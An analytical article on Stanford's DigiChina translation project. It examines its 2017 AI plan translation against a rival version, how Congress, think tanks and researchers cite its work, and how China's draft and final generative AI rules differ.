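# DigiChina's translations of Chinese technology policy: who cites them, and how they compare with other translation projects

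## What DigiChina is and how it makes a translation

DigiChina is a project at Stanford University that translates Chinese technology policy documents into English and publishes analysis of them. It says its first publications date from 2017, and it lists cybersecurity law, data governance, artificial intelligence (AI) and China's push for technological independence among its subjects. The translations are free to read, and other writers on China cite them. Those citations are the main public evidence of the project's influence, but they are easy to misread without knowing what DigiChina translated, when, and under which title.

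Chinese government bodies publish a great deal of policy, including laws, long-range plans and drafts for comment, which are proposed regulations released for public feedback that may change before they take effect. Few of the foreign officials, researchers and companies interested in these documents can read them in Chinese. In the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Q&A with Graham Webster of the Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance*, Webster, DigiChina's editor in chief, said that for anyone who reads Chinese "there's a lot that's publicly available". He was answering a view of Chinese technology policy that he described as common in Washington, "It's all a secret", though he granted that the political system is often opaque. A translation gives foreign readers the text that officials chose to publish, but not the arguments that came before it.

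### From informal group to Stanford project

DigiChina began as a loose collaboration among people at think tanks, consultancies and universities. Webster, then at Yale Law School's China centre, founded it with others, including Rogier Creemers of Leiden University in the Netherlands. The group then approached New America, a think tank in Washington, which hosted it. DigiChina published its first work in July 2017. According to an early announcement on its site, it had 12 contributing scholars from 10 organisations and a grant of $250,000 from the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative, a joint venture of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center and the MIT Media Lab.

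In June 2019 New America announced that it would run DigiChina jointly with Stanford's new Cyber Policy Center (New America 2019). Ian Wallace, who directed New America's cybersecurity work, said the project needed a university partner to achieve its potential. Webster moved to Stanford with the project, according to his biography there (CISAC, *Graham Webster*). According to New America's *Visit digichina.stanford.edu for new and updated DigiChina publications* (2021), all new work has appeared on the Stanford site since March 2021, the project republished its older work there that October, and any later corrections would be made only to the Stanford versions. Many translations from before 2021 therefore have two web addresses, and the older one may lead to an older text.

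The Ford Foundation became the main funder after the move. Webster said in the Stanford interview, given before the outcome of the 2020 US election was known, that Ford's grant would "keep the lights on for two years" and that hiring more editors and researchers would depend on further fundraising. By then DigiChina's small editorial team had drawn on more than 40 contributors, including professors, students and industry analysts, many of whom had jobs elsewhere. The Leiden Asia Centre supplied staff and student researchers.

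### Translating the 2017 AI plan

The project's best-known early translation is of the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan (AIDP), which China's cabinet, the State Council, released on 20 July 2017. The plan sets three deadlines, each with a general aim and a target for the size of the AI industry.

| Deadline | Aim for Chinese AI | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
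| 2020 | Keep step with advanced countries | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | Lead the world in some technologies and applications | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | Become the world's primary AI innovation centre | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan |

The document also lists weaknesses, including a lack of major original results in core algorithms and high-end chips. It contains a commitment to have the first AI laws and safety assessments in place by 2025.

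DigiChina's English text came out on 1 August, twelve days after the Chinese one. *Full Translation* (Creemers, Webster and colleagues, 2017) lists all four translators: Creemers, Webster, Paul Triolo of the consultancy Eurasia Group, and Elsa Kania. They thanked John Costello, a fellow at New America, for comments that improved the draft, took responsibility for any errors and gave an e-mail address for corrections. Square brackets mark words the translators added, as in "[China] must" where the Chinese sentence has no subject. The original PDF also linked to the Chinese text on the government's website.

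The translators published their opinions the same day in a separate document, so readers could quote the plan without adopting the translators' views, which differed in emphasis. In the first part of Creemers, Triolo and colleagues (2017), *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*, Creemers argued that the plan was closer to a wish list than to a moonshot with a single clear objective, and that some phrases were there only to placate rival parts of the bureaucracy. Creemers still expected Beijing to spend heavily on it, and thought it a mistake to read the plan as a bid for world domination. Triolo and Webster thought the Ministry of Science and Technology, which was losing influence and had reason to attach itself to AI, had helped shape the plan. They expected private companies to do most of the leading. Kania gave more weight to the funding and the military aspects, and thought China might overtake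 the United States.

An outsider could not have told from the translation alone which sentences were bureaucratic padding and which were backed by funding, so there is a case for publishing commentary with it. But this also means that the translators were the first to interpret the text for English-speaking readers.

When a law went through several drafts, DigiChina based each new translation on the previous one. The fullest example is the Personal Information Protection Law, China's main privacy statute. A topic guide by DigiChina (2021) links to translations of an October 2019 proposal by two scholars, the first official draft of October 2020, the second of April 2021 and the final text, which the legislature passed on 20 August 2021. Creemers and Webster (2021), in *Translation: Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China*, based the final version on the English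 of the second draft, which was itself based on the English of the first. They were already updating it on 22 August, two days after the law passed. This method is fast and keeps terms consistent between drafts, but it can carry an early mistake forward unless somebody checks the translation against the Chinese.

The successive versions also let readers see what officials changed. *Translation: Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (Toner, Creemers and Webster, 2022) has a summary of changes above the final text of China's rules on recommendation algorithms. The first change listed is that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, would now share enforcement with other bodies, including the industry ministry. By 2023 the notes on sources had also become more thorough. *Translation: 'Plan for the Overall Layout of Building a Digital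 China'*, by Webster, Neville and colleagues, names four translators and an editor, and links to both the Chinese page and an archived copy.

### "Next Generation" and "New Generation"

The AIDP translation was originally titled *A Next Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (Creemers, Webster and colleagues, 2017), and a copy of that PDF is still on a server at Florida State University's computer science department. The Chinese phrase *xin yidai* literally means "new generation", and DigiChina's other work soon settled on that wording, which appears in a paper by February 2018 (DigiChina, 2018). In October 2018 Webster changed the translation's title to match. A note at the top explains this and lists a new e-mail address for feedback as the only other change.

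The change was small, but it left the document with two English names in use. The *In Their Own Words* page on the website of the China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force institute, has "New Generation" in its heading and "Next Generation" in its introduction. A search for only one title will miss some of the citations.

The link in a citation can also point to the wrong document. *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) quotes DigiChina's translation of the plan and cites it under the "Next Generation" title, but the footnote links to the separate analysis. A later footnote cites DigiChina's translation of a follow-up plan for 2018 to 2020 and gives the same link. A count based on links would record two citations of the analysis and none of either translation.

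### A rival translation

The Foundation for Law and International Affairs (2017) also published a full English translation, *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*, by Flora Sapio, a scholar at the foundation, with a research assistant and an intern. DigiChina has described its own as the first complete English translation. That may well be right, but the foundation's text gives only the State Council's date of 8 July 2017, not its own publication date, so it doesn't show which translation came first.

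The wording differs in ways that matter to someone who quotes the plan. DigiChina says the economy moves towards "intelligentization", an awkward but literal translation of a term that Chinese planners also apply to warfare. The foundation uses "automation", which loses the connection to warfare. DigiChina's "two centennial goals" refers to targets for the hundredth anniversaries of the Communist Party and the People's Republic. The foundation translates this as "'two hundred years' goals", which is wrong. The foundation also adds "We shall" to many sentences that have no subject in Chinese, without brackets to mark the addition. This makes its version read more smoothly in places. The foundation's version also has more typing errors.

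The choice is less clear-cut in the plan's most famous line. In DigiChina's translation, China is to become "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030, while the foundation's version has "the major" centre. The Chinese word, *zhuyao*, can mean "main" or "major", and "main" is the stronger claim. A translator's choice can carry over into later work. *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* says China aims to be the world's "primary" leader in AI, which is broader than anything in that line of the translation.

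*Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics* (2019), a survey of AI policy around the world, cites the foundation's rival translation of the AIDP. It also cites Webster for another Chinese document, an industry pledge on self-discipline, so its authors knew of Webster's work but used a different translation for the plan. One paper on each side is too little evidence to tell which translation was more widely read. But a discussion of the AIDP in English is not by itself evidence of DigiChina's influence, even when the writer plainly worked from a translation.

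### From translation towards commentary

DigiChina's output is hard to count by year because its archive page shows no annual totals. The page has separate filters for translations and analysis, but it mixes new work with pieces from New America and another site, China Copyright and Media. According to the Stanford interview, DigiChina had produced more than 80 translations and analyses by 2020, or about two a month since it started. For later years, the best substitute for annual totals is the list of DigiChina's newsletter issues.

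| Year | Newsletter issues | Issues headed as translations |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 6 | 1 |
| 2024 | 2 | 0 |
| 2025, to May | 2 | 0 |

The only translation issue of the newsletter, in April 2023, presented China's draft rules on generative AI, which the Australian National University's repository also catalogues as DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023). DigiChina translated more than the newsletter's headlines show. The August 2023 issue advertised a forum on a model AI law by Chinese experts, and DigiChina also translated the model law; *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) cites that translation. With the "Digital China" plan from earlier in the year, this makes at least three translations in 2023. The newsletter's list and DigiChina's home page in June 2026 show no later translations, but neither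 is a full catalogue.

DigiChina continued to publish analysis after August 2023. *Mapping U.S.–China Data De-Risking* (Sacks, Luo and Webster 2024) examined both governments' barriers to data transfers, and an essay in October 2024 returned to China's rules on those transfers. On 7 February 2025 the newsletter carried a piece on China's new AI safety institute, CnAISDA, which DigiChina presented as a bid to join global discussions after the international network of such institutes had started without China. In May 2025 eight specialists discussed what was new, old and missing in the message Xi Jinping gave at the second study session on AI held by the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, which had held its first in 2018.

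The largest recent item is *Beyond DeepSeek*, a December 2025 brief produced with Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). DigiChina's page for the brief describes it as a survey of Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with profiles of four model families. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong et al., 2025) found that government support had played a substantial part in the models' success but was not guaranteed to continue. Such a brief draws on Chinese sources, but it gives other researchers findings to cite rather than a Chinese document in English.

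The evidence points to a move from translation to commentary after 2023, though DigiChina had published commentary from its first weeks, and a New America page from about 2020 already lists several articles on Chinese AI beside a single translation. After 2023, translations became rare, while analysis continued at a slower pace. Money may be part of the reason, since Webster said much depended on fundraising, but that is a guess. In June 2026 the newest item on the home page was still the brief from the previous December. Webster's *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026), on the future of China's open models, appeared that August in an outside publication, Tech Policy Press.

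## Citations in Congress and the US government

US government documents about Chinese AI have cited DigiChina since at least 2020, usually for its translation of the AIDP. Most of these citations only identify the plan and give readers a place to find it in English. Any accurate translation would serve that purpose, as would a link to the Chinese original. In a few cases, the writer quotes the English or draws a conclusion from a particular word. One way to distinguish the two is to ask whether the writer would have made the same claim using another competent translation. If so, the citation shows that DigiChina's text was useful to have, but it is poor evidence that the text changed what anyone thought.

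Much of what Congress publishes on this subject comes from research staff, commissions that Congress set up, and outside experts who testify, so a footnote in one of their documents does not mean that any member of Congress read the translation.

### A background report, a reprint and a commission

The Congressional Research Service (CRS) writes background reports for members of Congress. Its *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2020) mentions the AIDP in the second sentence of the introduction. Daniel Hoadley, an Air Force fellow, wrote the original version, and the CRS analyst Kelley Sayler updated it. The November 2020 edition describes the AIDP as China's strategy "detailing its plan to take the lead in AI by 2030". The footnote credits the translation to New America and links to the original PDF. It does not mention DigiChina, so a search for that name would miss it. The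 footnote still uses the "Next Generation" title that Webster dropped in 2018, so it probably dates from an earlier edition.

"Take the lead" is a paraphrase, and DigiChina's "primary" supports it better than the rival translation's "major" does. But the plan's goal of leading the world in some technologies by 2025 also supports it, and the footnote also lists a *Wired* article about an AI arms race, so CRS would probably have written the same sentence with the other translation. CRS uses the plan as background, next to Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI "will rule the world". The summary ends with questions for Congress, such as how to manage the AI competition globally, none of which the plan answers.

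The China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force research body, republished the whole translation in about 2021. On its page, the institute names the four translators, thanks DigiChina, New America and Stanford's Cyber Policy Center, and refers readers to DigiChina for more translations. The introduction, taken from New America, describes the plan as "aspirational" and the translators as experienced linguists who know China's science establishment. The institute makes no argument from the text, but it chose to distribute this translation when it could have made its own. That is better evidence of trust than a footnote, though it doesn't show who in the Air Force read the translation.

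Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence to advise on AI, with 15 members from business, universities and the national security world. Its *Draft Final Report* (2021) cites only the same AIDP translation for a much bolder claim, that since 2017 China had had AI goals "tied to specific timelines with resources backed by committed leadership", with the aim of leading the world by 2030.

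The translation supports the claim about timelines, but it is weaker evidence of resources and commitment, because a government may not fund what it promises in a published plan. The translators had also disagreed about how much weight to give the plan. Neither the draft's sentence nor its footnote mentions these doubts. The next sentence, which has no footnote, describes a "centrally-directed systematic plan" to extract AI knowledge from abroad through espionage, recruitment and investment. A hurried reader could easily think that this claim also comes from the AIDP.

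The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence did use some of DigiChina's analysis. It cites an article by Benjamin Larsen from a 2019 DigiChina collection, along with a newspaper report and a think-tank paper, for its claim that China backs "national champion" firms such as Huawei and Baidu. It also cites Kania, one of the plan's translators, on the Chinese military's embrace of "intelligentized war". Those citations are to Kania's testimony to another congressional body and a paper for the Brookings Institution, so they would not be included in a count of DigiChina citations.

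The commission's final report opens with *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, by Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Robert Work. They say they take seriously China's ambition to overtake the United States as the world's AI leader "within a decade", and they ask for $40 billion for federal AI research and perhaps $35 billion for chip manufacturing. China's ambition is plainly part of their case for the money, but they neither name the plan nor cite a source for it. Letters of this kind rarely have footnotes, so this is weak evidence either way. It does show that people in their position could by then mention the 2030 goal without a reference.

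### One analyst in two jobs

Ngor Luong has cited DigiChina in two documents for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), a body created by Congress that holds hearings and reports to it every year. The first was testimony on 1 February 2024, when Luong worked at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank that publishes its own translations. *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (Luong, 2024) opens with the AIDP. Its first footnote cites both the Chinese text and DigiChina's English translation to support the statement that the plan calls on state and non-state actors to help the central government pursue global leadership in AI. A later footnote refers back to the plan for the 2030 goal.

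Both footnotes only identify the plan. Elsewhere, without a footnote, Luong quotes the plan's description of AI as "a new focus of international competition" and its call for Chinese firms to "go out" into the world economy. The quotations presumably come from DigiChina's translation, the only one of the plan that the testimony cites.

The testimony relies more on DigiChina's English when it quotes a speech by Xi Jinping, which DigiChina published in March 2021. Xi calls China's capacity to turn scientific achievements into practical applications "weak". Luong uses this to show that the leadership recognises the problem and is pushing for practical results. The translators' choice of word matters here, because a milder one would have made the quotation less useful. But Luong also had a CSET report by Ben Murphy, which found that Chinese universities and laboratories struggle to connect basic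 research with commercial products. Murphy is the first translator listed for Xi's speech and had written an earlier CSET paper with Luong, so Luong quite possibly learned of the translation from a colleague.

Both DigiChina web addresses in the testimony are missing hyphens, perhaps because somebody copied them from another document. A program that counts exact links would miss both citations. The footnote on the AIDP is especially easy to miss because DigiChina's name appears only inside the damaged address.

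In six footnotes, Luong cited CSET's translations of five other Chinese documents, including China's five-year plan for 2021 to 2025 and draft safety requirements for generative AI. For the three main AI regulations, on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI, Luong used China Law Translate, a public website of English translations of Chinese laws, although DigiChina had also translated the final rules on recommendation algorithms. The testimony quotes the prohibitions in the first two regulations at some length, using a translation other than DigiChina's.

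None of Luong's three recommendations depends on a DigiChina text. Luong recommended tighter wording in the rules on US investment in Chinese military AI, mainly on the evidence that 4Paradigm, a Chinese company with civilian products, had also sold software to the military. Luong also recommended closer coordination with allies on tracking investment. The third recommendation was for better assessments of Chinese technology from open sources, and Luong mentioned a CSET proposal for a centre outside the intelligence agencies to do this work. This recommendation is an argument for the kind of work DigiChina does.

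The hearing contributed to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies*, a chapter of its 2024 annual report. This chapter is the best place to look for evidence that a translation influenced a formal recommendation. Its first recommendation is that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI at least as good as humans in every cognitive domain. Luong had not proposed this, and none of the chapter's recommendations names a Chinese plan.

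One of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's recommendations is close to Luong's testimony. The Commission wanted Congress to stop China-based investors from getting board seats and information rights in strategic technology sectors. Luong had testified that Chinese AI companies, like others, may invest in foreign firms to learn about their technology, and had connected such investment with the AIDP's call to "go out". But the chapter also draws on other experts and the Commission's own research, and the recommendation cites no source. The translation may have played a small part in the recommendation, but nothing shows that it did.

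By March 2026 Luong had joined the USCC's staff. Luong argues in *Two Loops* (2026) that China benefits twice from releasing AI models that anyone can download. Developers around the world improve the models, and Chinese factories that use them produce data for training better ones. US export controls on advanced chips target the training of the largest models and do little about the factories. Six of the paper's 134 endnotes cite DigiChina's work.

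| DigiChina work | Endnotes | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| AIDP translation | 30, 41, 42 | The origins of China's policies on spreading AI through the economy and on open-source platforms |
| *Beyond DeepSeek* | 32, 110 | A table of leading Chinese labs; the point that some labs attracted engineers and capital through open models |
| Translation of Xi's October 2021 speech on the digital economy | 62 | Xi's description of data as "a new production factor" |

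Four of the six endnotes cite translations, which cover two documents. Luong cites CSET translations in seven endnotes. These cover four documents, including the government's August 2025 opinions on the "AI Plus" initiative. Luong uses the AIDP translation for the history and CSET's translation of the AI Plus opinions for current policy.

The quotation from Xi is the only one in the paper that uses DigiChina's English. It helps to show that Beijing has long valued data, a premise of the argument about factories. In the same sentence, Luong adds that the Communist Party formally made data a "factor of production" in 2020, citing the Chinese document. "Production factor" and "factor of production" mean the same thing, so using another translation would not change the argument. The paper dates Xi's description of data to "as early as 2017", but the speech in the endnote is from 2021. A reader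 would have to check the translation to see whether Xi was recalling an earlier remark.

A different translation problem is much more important to the argument of *Two Loops*. The Chinese term *tongyong rengong zhineng* can be translated as either "general artificial intelligence" or "artificial general intelligence". Luong argues that Chinese documents use it to mean AI that can do many kinds of tasks but isn't necessarily as intelligent as a human. If that is right, official Chinese support for "general AI" is not necessarily support for a race to AGI. This reading would also fit the paper's view that China is betting on widespread use. Its sources include a CSET study and CSET's translation of the "AI Plus" opinions, but nothing from DigiChina.

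Only endnote 110 falls in the part of the paper about US policy. It supports a passage suggesting that Congress could consider whether American schools and training programmes prepare people to work with AI. No other citation in these documents connects DigiChina's work more closely to a suggestion to Congress, and this one does so only loosely. *Beyond DeepSeek*, which is an analysis rather than a translation, is one of four sources in the endnote and supports a remark about Chinese labs, not the suggestion itself. The endnote credits it to Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, so DigiChina's name again appears only in the web address. *Two Loops* also has a disclaimer that publication does not necessarily mean the Commission or any commissioner endorses its views.

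Luong's two documents suggest that analysts take their sources with them when they change jobs, since both cite the AIDP translation and CSET's English version of the 2021 five-year plan. Somebody who already has a text they trust has little reason to look for another. Luong did change the footnote for the 2026 document, which credits Webster and DigiChina by name and links to Stanford. But the CRS report and the AI commission had cited the AIDP translation years earlier, so Luong may have used it just because it was the standard one. Either way, the two documents show one analyst's habits and should not count as two separate signs that the USCC relies on DigiChina.

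### Testimony to the House

On 16 April 2026 Kyle Chan, a fellow at Brookings, testified to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party at a hearing called "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge". On its first page, *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D* (Chan, 2026) links to DigiChina for the 2017 plan and to CSET for the "AI Plus" opinions, in a sentence that describes the two programmes as efforts to bring AI into manufacturing, healthcare, education and other fields. The sentence quotes neither document and uses the links only to identify them.

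CRS and the AI commission had earlier cited the translation for China's ambition to lead the world by 2030. Chan cites it to support a quite different reading, that Chinese policymakers care less about reaching AGI than about using AI throughout the economy. The plan is consistent with both readings, since it sets deadlines for world leadership and targets for AI-related industries. Between 2020 and 2026 the debate in Washington changed while the English text stayed much the same, which is a reason to doubt that the translation shaped the views of the people who cited it.

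Chan's policy advice does not depend on the plan either. Chan told the committee that export controls slow China in the near term but also push it to build its own chip industry, and that most of the US effort should go into strengthening American AI. The evidence for this is mainly about chips, including their production, performance and manufacturing equipment.

No law, formal recommendation or statement by a member of Congress is known to rely on a DigiChina text. Chan testified as an outside witness, as Luong did in 2024, and a committee does not endorse testimony by publishing it. These documents are a small part of what Congress and its agencies produce, so stronger examples may exist, such as a member reading from a translation at a hearing or a bill repeating DigiChina's wording in its findings.

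## Use by think tanks, journalists and AI governance researchers

Many of the think-tank researchers who cite DigiChina read Chinese, and several have written for it. A citation from one of them suggests that someone able to check the translation against the Chinese was satisfied with it, but it may also be a courtesy to colleagues.

### Carnegie and CSET

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington, has published two substantial papers on Chinese AI policy. The first, *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023), by Carnegie fellow Matt Sheehan, traces finished regulations back to the academics, companies and officials who shaped them. It lists the main Chinese documents in a table, usually with one link to the Chinese and another labelled "English Translation". The labels do not name the translators.

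Sheehan probably used more than one translation of the 2023 draft rules on generative AI, or combined one with his own reading of the Chinese, though the differences in wording don't affect his argument. He calls the rules by DigiChina's title, and in one place the paper has "reflect Socialist Core Values", which is almost exactly DigiChina's phrase. Elsewhere it has "embody Core Socialist Values", and it quotes the draft as requiring the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of training data, where DigiChina has "veracity" instead of "truth".

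The Carnegie Endowment returned to the subject in 2025 with a history of Chinese AI policy since 2017. At least three of its 92 notes cite DigiChina. One cites the AIDP translation on China's ambition to lead in AI by 2030. Another cites a 2019 translation of principles for "responsible AI", by Lorand Laskai and Webster, on the science ministry's creation of advisory committees. The third cites DigiChina's forum on Xi's 2025 message to the Politburo for his warning that AI could bring unprecedented risks. Carnegie also prints that warning in Chinese, so readers of Chinese can check the English.

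The paper cites China Law Translate for the regulations themselves, as Luong did in the 2024 testimony to the USCC. It cites five texts from the site, including the draft and final rules on generative AI.

CSET has a closer connection with DigiChina than its footnotes show. Its website carried the announcement of DigiChina's first special report, a collection on AI policy in China by 14 specialists. The announcement reads as if DigiChina wrote it. In DigiChina's forum *How Will China's Generative AI Regulations Shape the Future?* (2023), specialists commented on China's draft generative AI regulations. Carnegie similarly lists the forum among its own media work and quotes two sentences from Sheehan's contribution.

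The forum shows how small this circle is. Four people translated the draft for DigiChina: Creemers, Helen Toner of CSET, Seaton Huang of the Council on Foreign Relations, and Zac Haluza, an associate editor at DigiChina. All four also wrote for DigiChina's forum. So did Paul Triolo, by then at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, who had helped translate the AIDP six years earlier.

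Counting links would make the CSET and Carnegie pages look like interest from two outside institutions, when at least one of them was publicising its own staff's work. A better count would exclude DigiChina contributors, or at least list them separately, and would count people instead of footnotes. The insiders' citations are still useful evidence, because these readers are the best able to spot a bad translation and can use other translations. For example, Sheehan discussed the generative AI draft in DigiChina's forum, yet Carnegie's 2025 paper cites China Law Translate for the same draft.

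### Journalists

There is much less evidence on journalists, and it comes from one newsletter. ChinaTalk's *China's New AI Regulations* discusses how the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), might enforce its rules on generative AI. The article uses China Law Translate's version and mentions that DigiChina had "put together another translation". A loose count would include this mention as a citation, although the article didn't use DigiChina's translation.

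One specialist newsletter doesn't show how newspapers and broadcasters use DigiChina's translations. A study of their coverage would need to separate articles that quote or link to a translation from those that only quote Webster, because a reporter who interviewed him for his expert opinion may never have opened the translation.

### AI governance researchers

Some academics cite the Chinese texts directly. Zhang (2024), in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, links to Chinese government pages for the rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI. But the English titles in Zhang's footnotes for the first two are the same as DigiChina's, including the awkward "Internet Information Service Deep Synthesis Management Provisions". China Law Translate calls those rules "Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information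 Services". Zhang may well have consulted DigiChina's translations, though two people translating literally could arrive at the same titles. If Zhang did consult them, a search of footnotes would miss that influence.

Databases can hide a translation's origin too. AGORA, a collection of AI laws and policies from CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory, has entries for both the draft and final versions of China's generative AI rules. AGORA's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) reproduces DigiChina's translation of the draft, including the bracketed words its translators added. The entry for the final rules credits China Law Translate, but the draft's entry appears to credit no translator, so a researcher who quotes it could be using DigiChina's English without knowing it.

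The Australian National University's copy of DigiChina's translation is better labelled. The repository marks it as a draft and gives an access date of 17 May 2023, a week after public comments closed.

The AIDP is the only DigiChina translation that more than one author is known to have cited in 2025 and 2026. Carnegie's 2025 paper, Luong's *Two Loops* and Chan's testimony all cite it, but none of these is an academic article. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, the only research paper known to cite DigiChina in those years, cites the model AI law instead. One paper is too small a sample to show what academics prefer, but the other three citations suggest that policy writers still usually start from the nine-year-old plan.

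### The generative AI rules, before and after

The CAC released its draft rules on generative AI on 11 April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT appeared, and invited comments until 10 May. The translation by Toner and colleagues gives the draft's date but not its own publication date. The forum links to the translation, and Carnegie dates the forum to 19 April, so the translation probably came out within about a week of the draft. China Law Translate had already produced a version, which the translators consulted during editing.

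The final rules, which took effect on 15 August 2023, differ from the draft on most of the points that had worried companies. AGORA's copy of the rules, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), uses China Law Translate's English text.

| Subject | April draft | Final rules |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Providers must ensure that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers must take effective measures to improve these qualities |
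| Generated content | Must be true and accurate | Providers must take effective measures to make it more accurate and reliable |
| Prohibited content | Prevent a repeat within three months, for example by retraining the model | Stop and remove it promptly, correct the model and report to the authorities, with no three-month deadline |
| Security assessment | Required before any service opens to the public | Required only for services able to influence public opinion or mobilise people |
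| Profiling users from what they type | Banned | No specific ban |
| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan in serious cases not covered by other laws | No separate fine, though penalties under other laws still apply |

The first two changes matter most to developers. A language model learns from huge quantities of text, much of it from the internet, and nobody can guarantee that all of it is true or that a chatbot will never make something up. Sun and Zeng, in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, describe the change as a move from judging results to judging conduct. A provider could break the draft rules despite doing its best, but under the final text a serious effort counts in its favour.

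The end of the separate fine matters much less, because even 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) would have been trivial for a large technology company. The serious threat was an order to suspend the service, which is still a possible penalty.

Some duties became heavier. Providers must now report illegal content to the authorities, and under a new article, the CAC must have other agencies block foreign services that break Chinese rules. Sun and Zeng think inspectors can now demand actual training data and algorithms, whereas the draft required only descriptions. The text requires providers to explain their training data and algorithms and to give "necessary technical, data, and other supports", so Sun and Zeng's reading is possible but not certain.

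The change in scope raises a translation problem. In DigiChina's English, the draft applies to the research, development and use of generative AI products, "and to the provision of services to the public", which makes research look like a separate regulated activity. Toner noticed that this didn't fit the later articles, which cover only providers, and asked in the forum what had led to the "seeming contradiction". The Chinese sentence can also be read, perhaps more naturally, as covering only those who develop or use such products to serve the public. On that reading, the contradiction is much smaller and comes partly from the English translation. Yan Luo and Xuezi Dan, two lawyers in the same forum, described the draft as covering services "provided to the public" and did not raise the question of research.

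The final rules explicitly exempt companies, universities and others that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* (2023) lists the narrower scope first among four major changes and calls the words "to the public" an important addition. The draft already had those words, but not the explicit exemption.

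According to the Carnegie Endowment, the draft met unprecedented resistance from China's AI policy community. Scholars held roundtables and published suggested changes, while Baidu and other large companies lobbied quietly. The economy was weak, and youth unemployment reached 21.3 per cent that June. Sun and Zeng also say that input from companies and legal experts appears to have led to several changes. They report that the CAC approved the final version internally on 23 May, 13 days after comments closed. If so, either the CAC made the main concessions very quickly or it had begun revising before the deadline.

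Someone who cites only the draft will therefore think that Chinese law requires chatbots to tell the truth and every public chatbot to undergo a security assessment. They could easily conclude that Beijing has stifled its own AI industry. The draft's ban on profiling could also lead them to think that Chinese users are better protected than they are.

The forum's contributors mostly avoided these errors by writing conditionally. Toner expected the data requirements to leave Chinese developers short of training material, but wondered which provisions would survive the comment period. Kimball Chen, a student editor at DigiChina, warned of a heavy burden on companies "[i]f enacted without revisions". Someone quoting the forum a year later could easily omit these qualifications.

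Because of the dates, even a careful author could easily confuse the draft with the final rules. Sheehan's 2023 paper, which discusses the draft at length, came out on 10 July, the date on the final rules. Carnegie later added a notice to the web version that the new text was "significantly less restrictive". The title of DigiChina's page includes "Draft for Comment" and "April 2023", but the page has no notice that final rules followed, and DigiChina does not appear to have translated them. AGORA's entry for the draft still describes it as "not yet enacted", based on a copy from October 2024, 14 months after the final rules took effect. Carnegie's 2025 paper explains the revision well, but its note on the order of signatures on the final rules mistakenly cites the draft, which the CAC had issued alone.

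The draft is still worth citing as evidence of what the CAC first wanted. Comparing it with the final version shows where the regulator made concessions.

### How much the documents reveal

Researchers also disagree about what a document can prove, even when it is final and accurately translated. Webster has warned that people who adopt frames such as an "AI arms race" prejudge the evidence. The AIDP is the document usually cited to support that frame, and the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence cited it as proof of China's commitment.

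The best argument for taking the plan this seriously is that people in China acted on it. Carnegie's 2025 paper describes it as a catalyst that set ministries, provinces and companies to work. Provinces wrote their own AI strategies and competed for companies with subsidies. China's share of the world's investment in AI start-ups rose from 11 per cent in 2016 to 48 per cent in 2017, ahead of the United States. According to the paper, Chinese leaders saw AI as a field in which state direction could help close the technological gap with America. On this view, the plan worked as an instruction, and foreigners who dismissed it as rhetoric would have failed to anticipate these developments.

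The investment figures are weaker evidence than they look. The State Council released the plan in late July 2017, when more than half of that year's investment period had passed. Carnegie also says the government's venture capital system dated from 2005 and added an average of 238 funds a year between 2013 and 2018. The plan directed existing money towards AI, which still matters, but this makes it hard to tell how much of the boom would have happened without it. Wanting to catch up with a richer competitor is also common in industrial policy and does not by itself amount to an arms race.

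Zhang gives the best reason not to read the rules literally. The Chinese government makes AI policy, invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products, so it has little reason to regulate them harshly. Zhang argues that the recent rules give the public little protection and serve mainly to signal to industry that the state wants growth. If so, even an accurate translation can mislead readers who assume that officials intend to enforce every obligation. Carnegie made a related point about plans in mid-2025, when it found no detailed programme behind the "AI Plus" slogan and called it a "policy meme", useful to officials and companies seeking support for their own projects.

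Sheehan objects both to people who ignore Chinese regulations and to those who use them as props. The first group argues that the texts are meaningless because Xi and the Communist Party can disregard their own rules. As an example of the second, Sheehan cites Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, who called China's efforts a "wake up call to the nation". Sheehan thinks leading the world in AI regulation is only a small bonus for Beijing. China's first major AI rules covered recommendation algorithms, a minor topic in the international debate, and did not contain the term "artificial intelligence".

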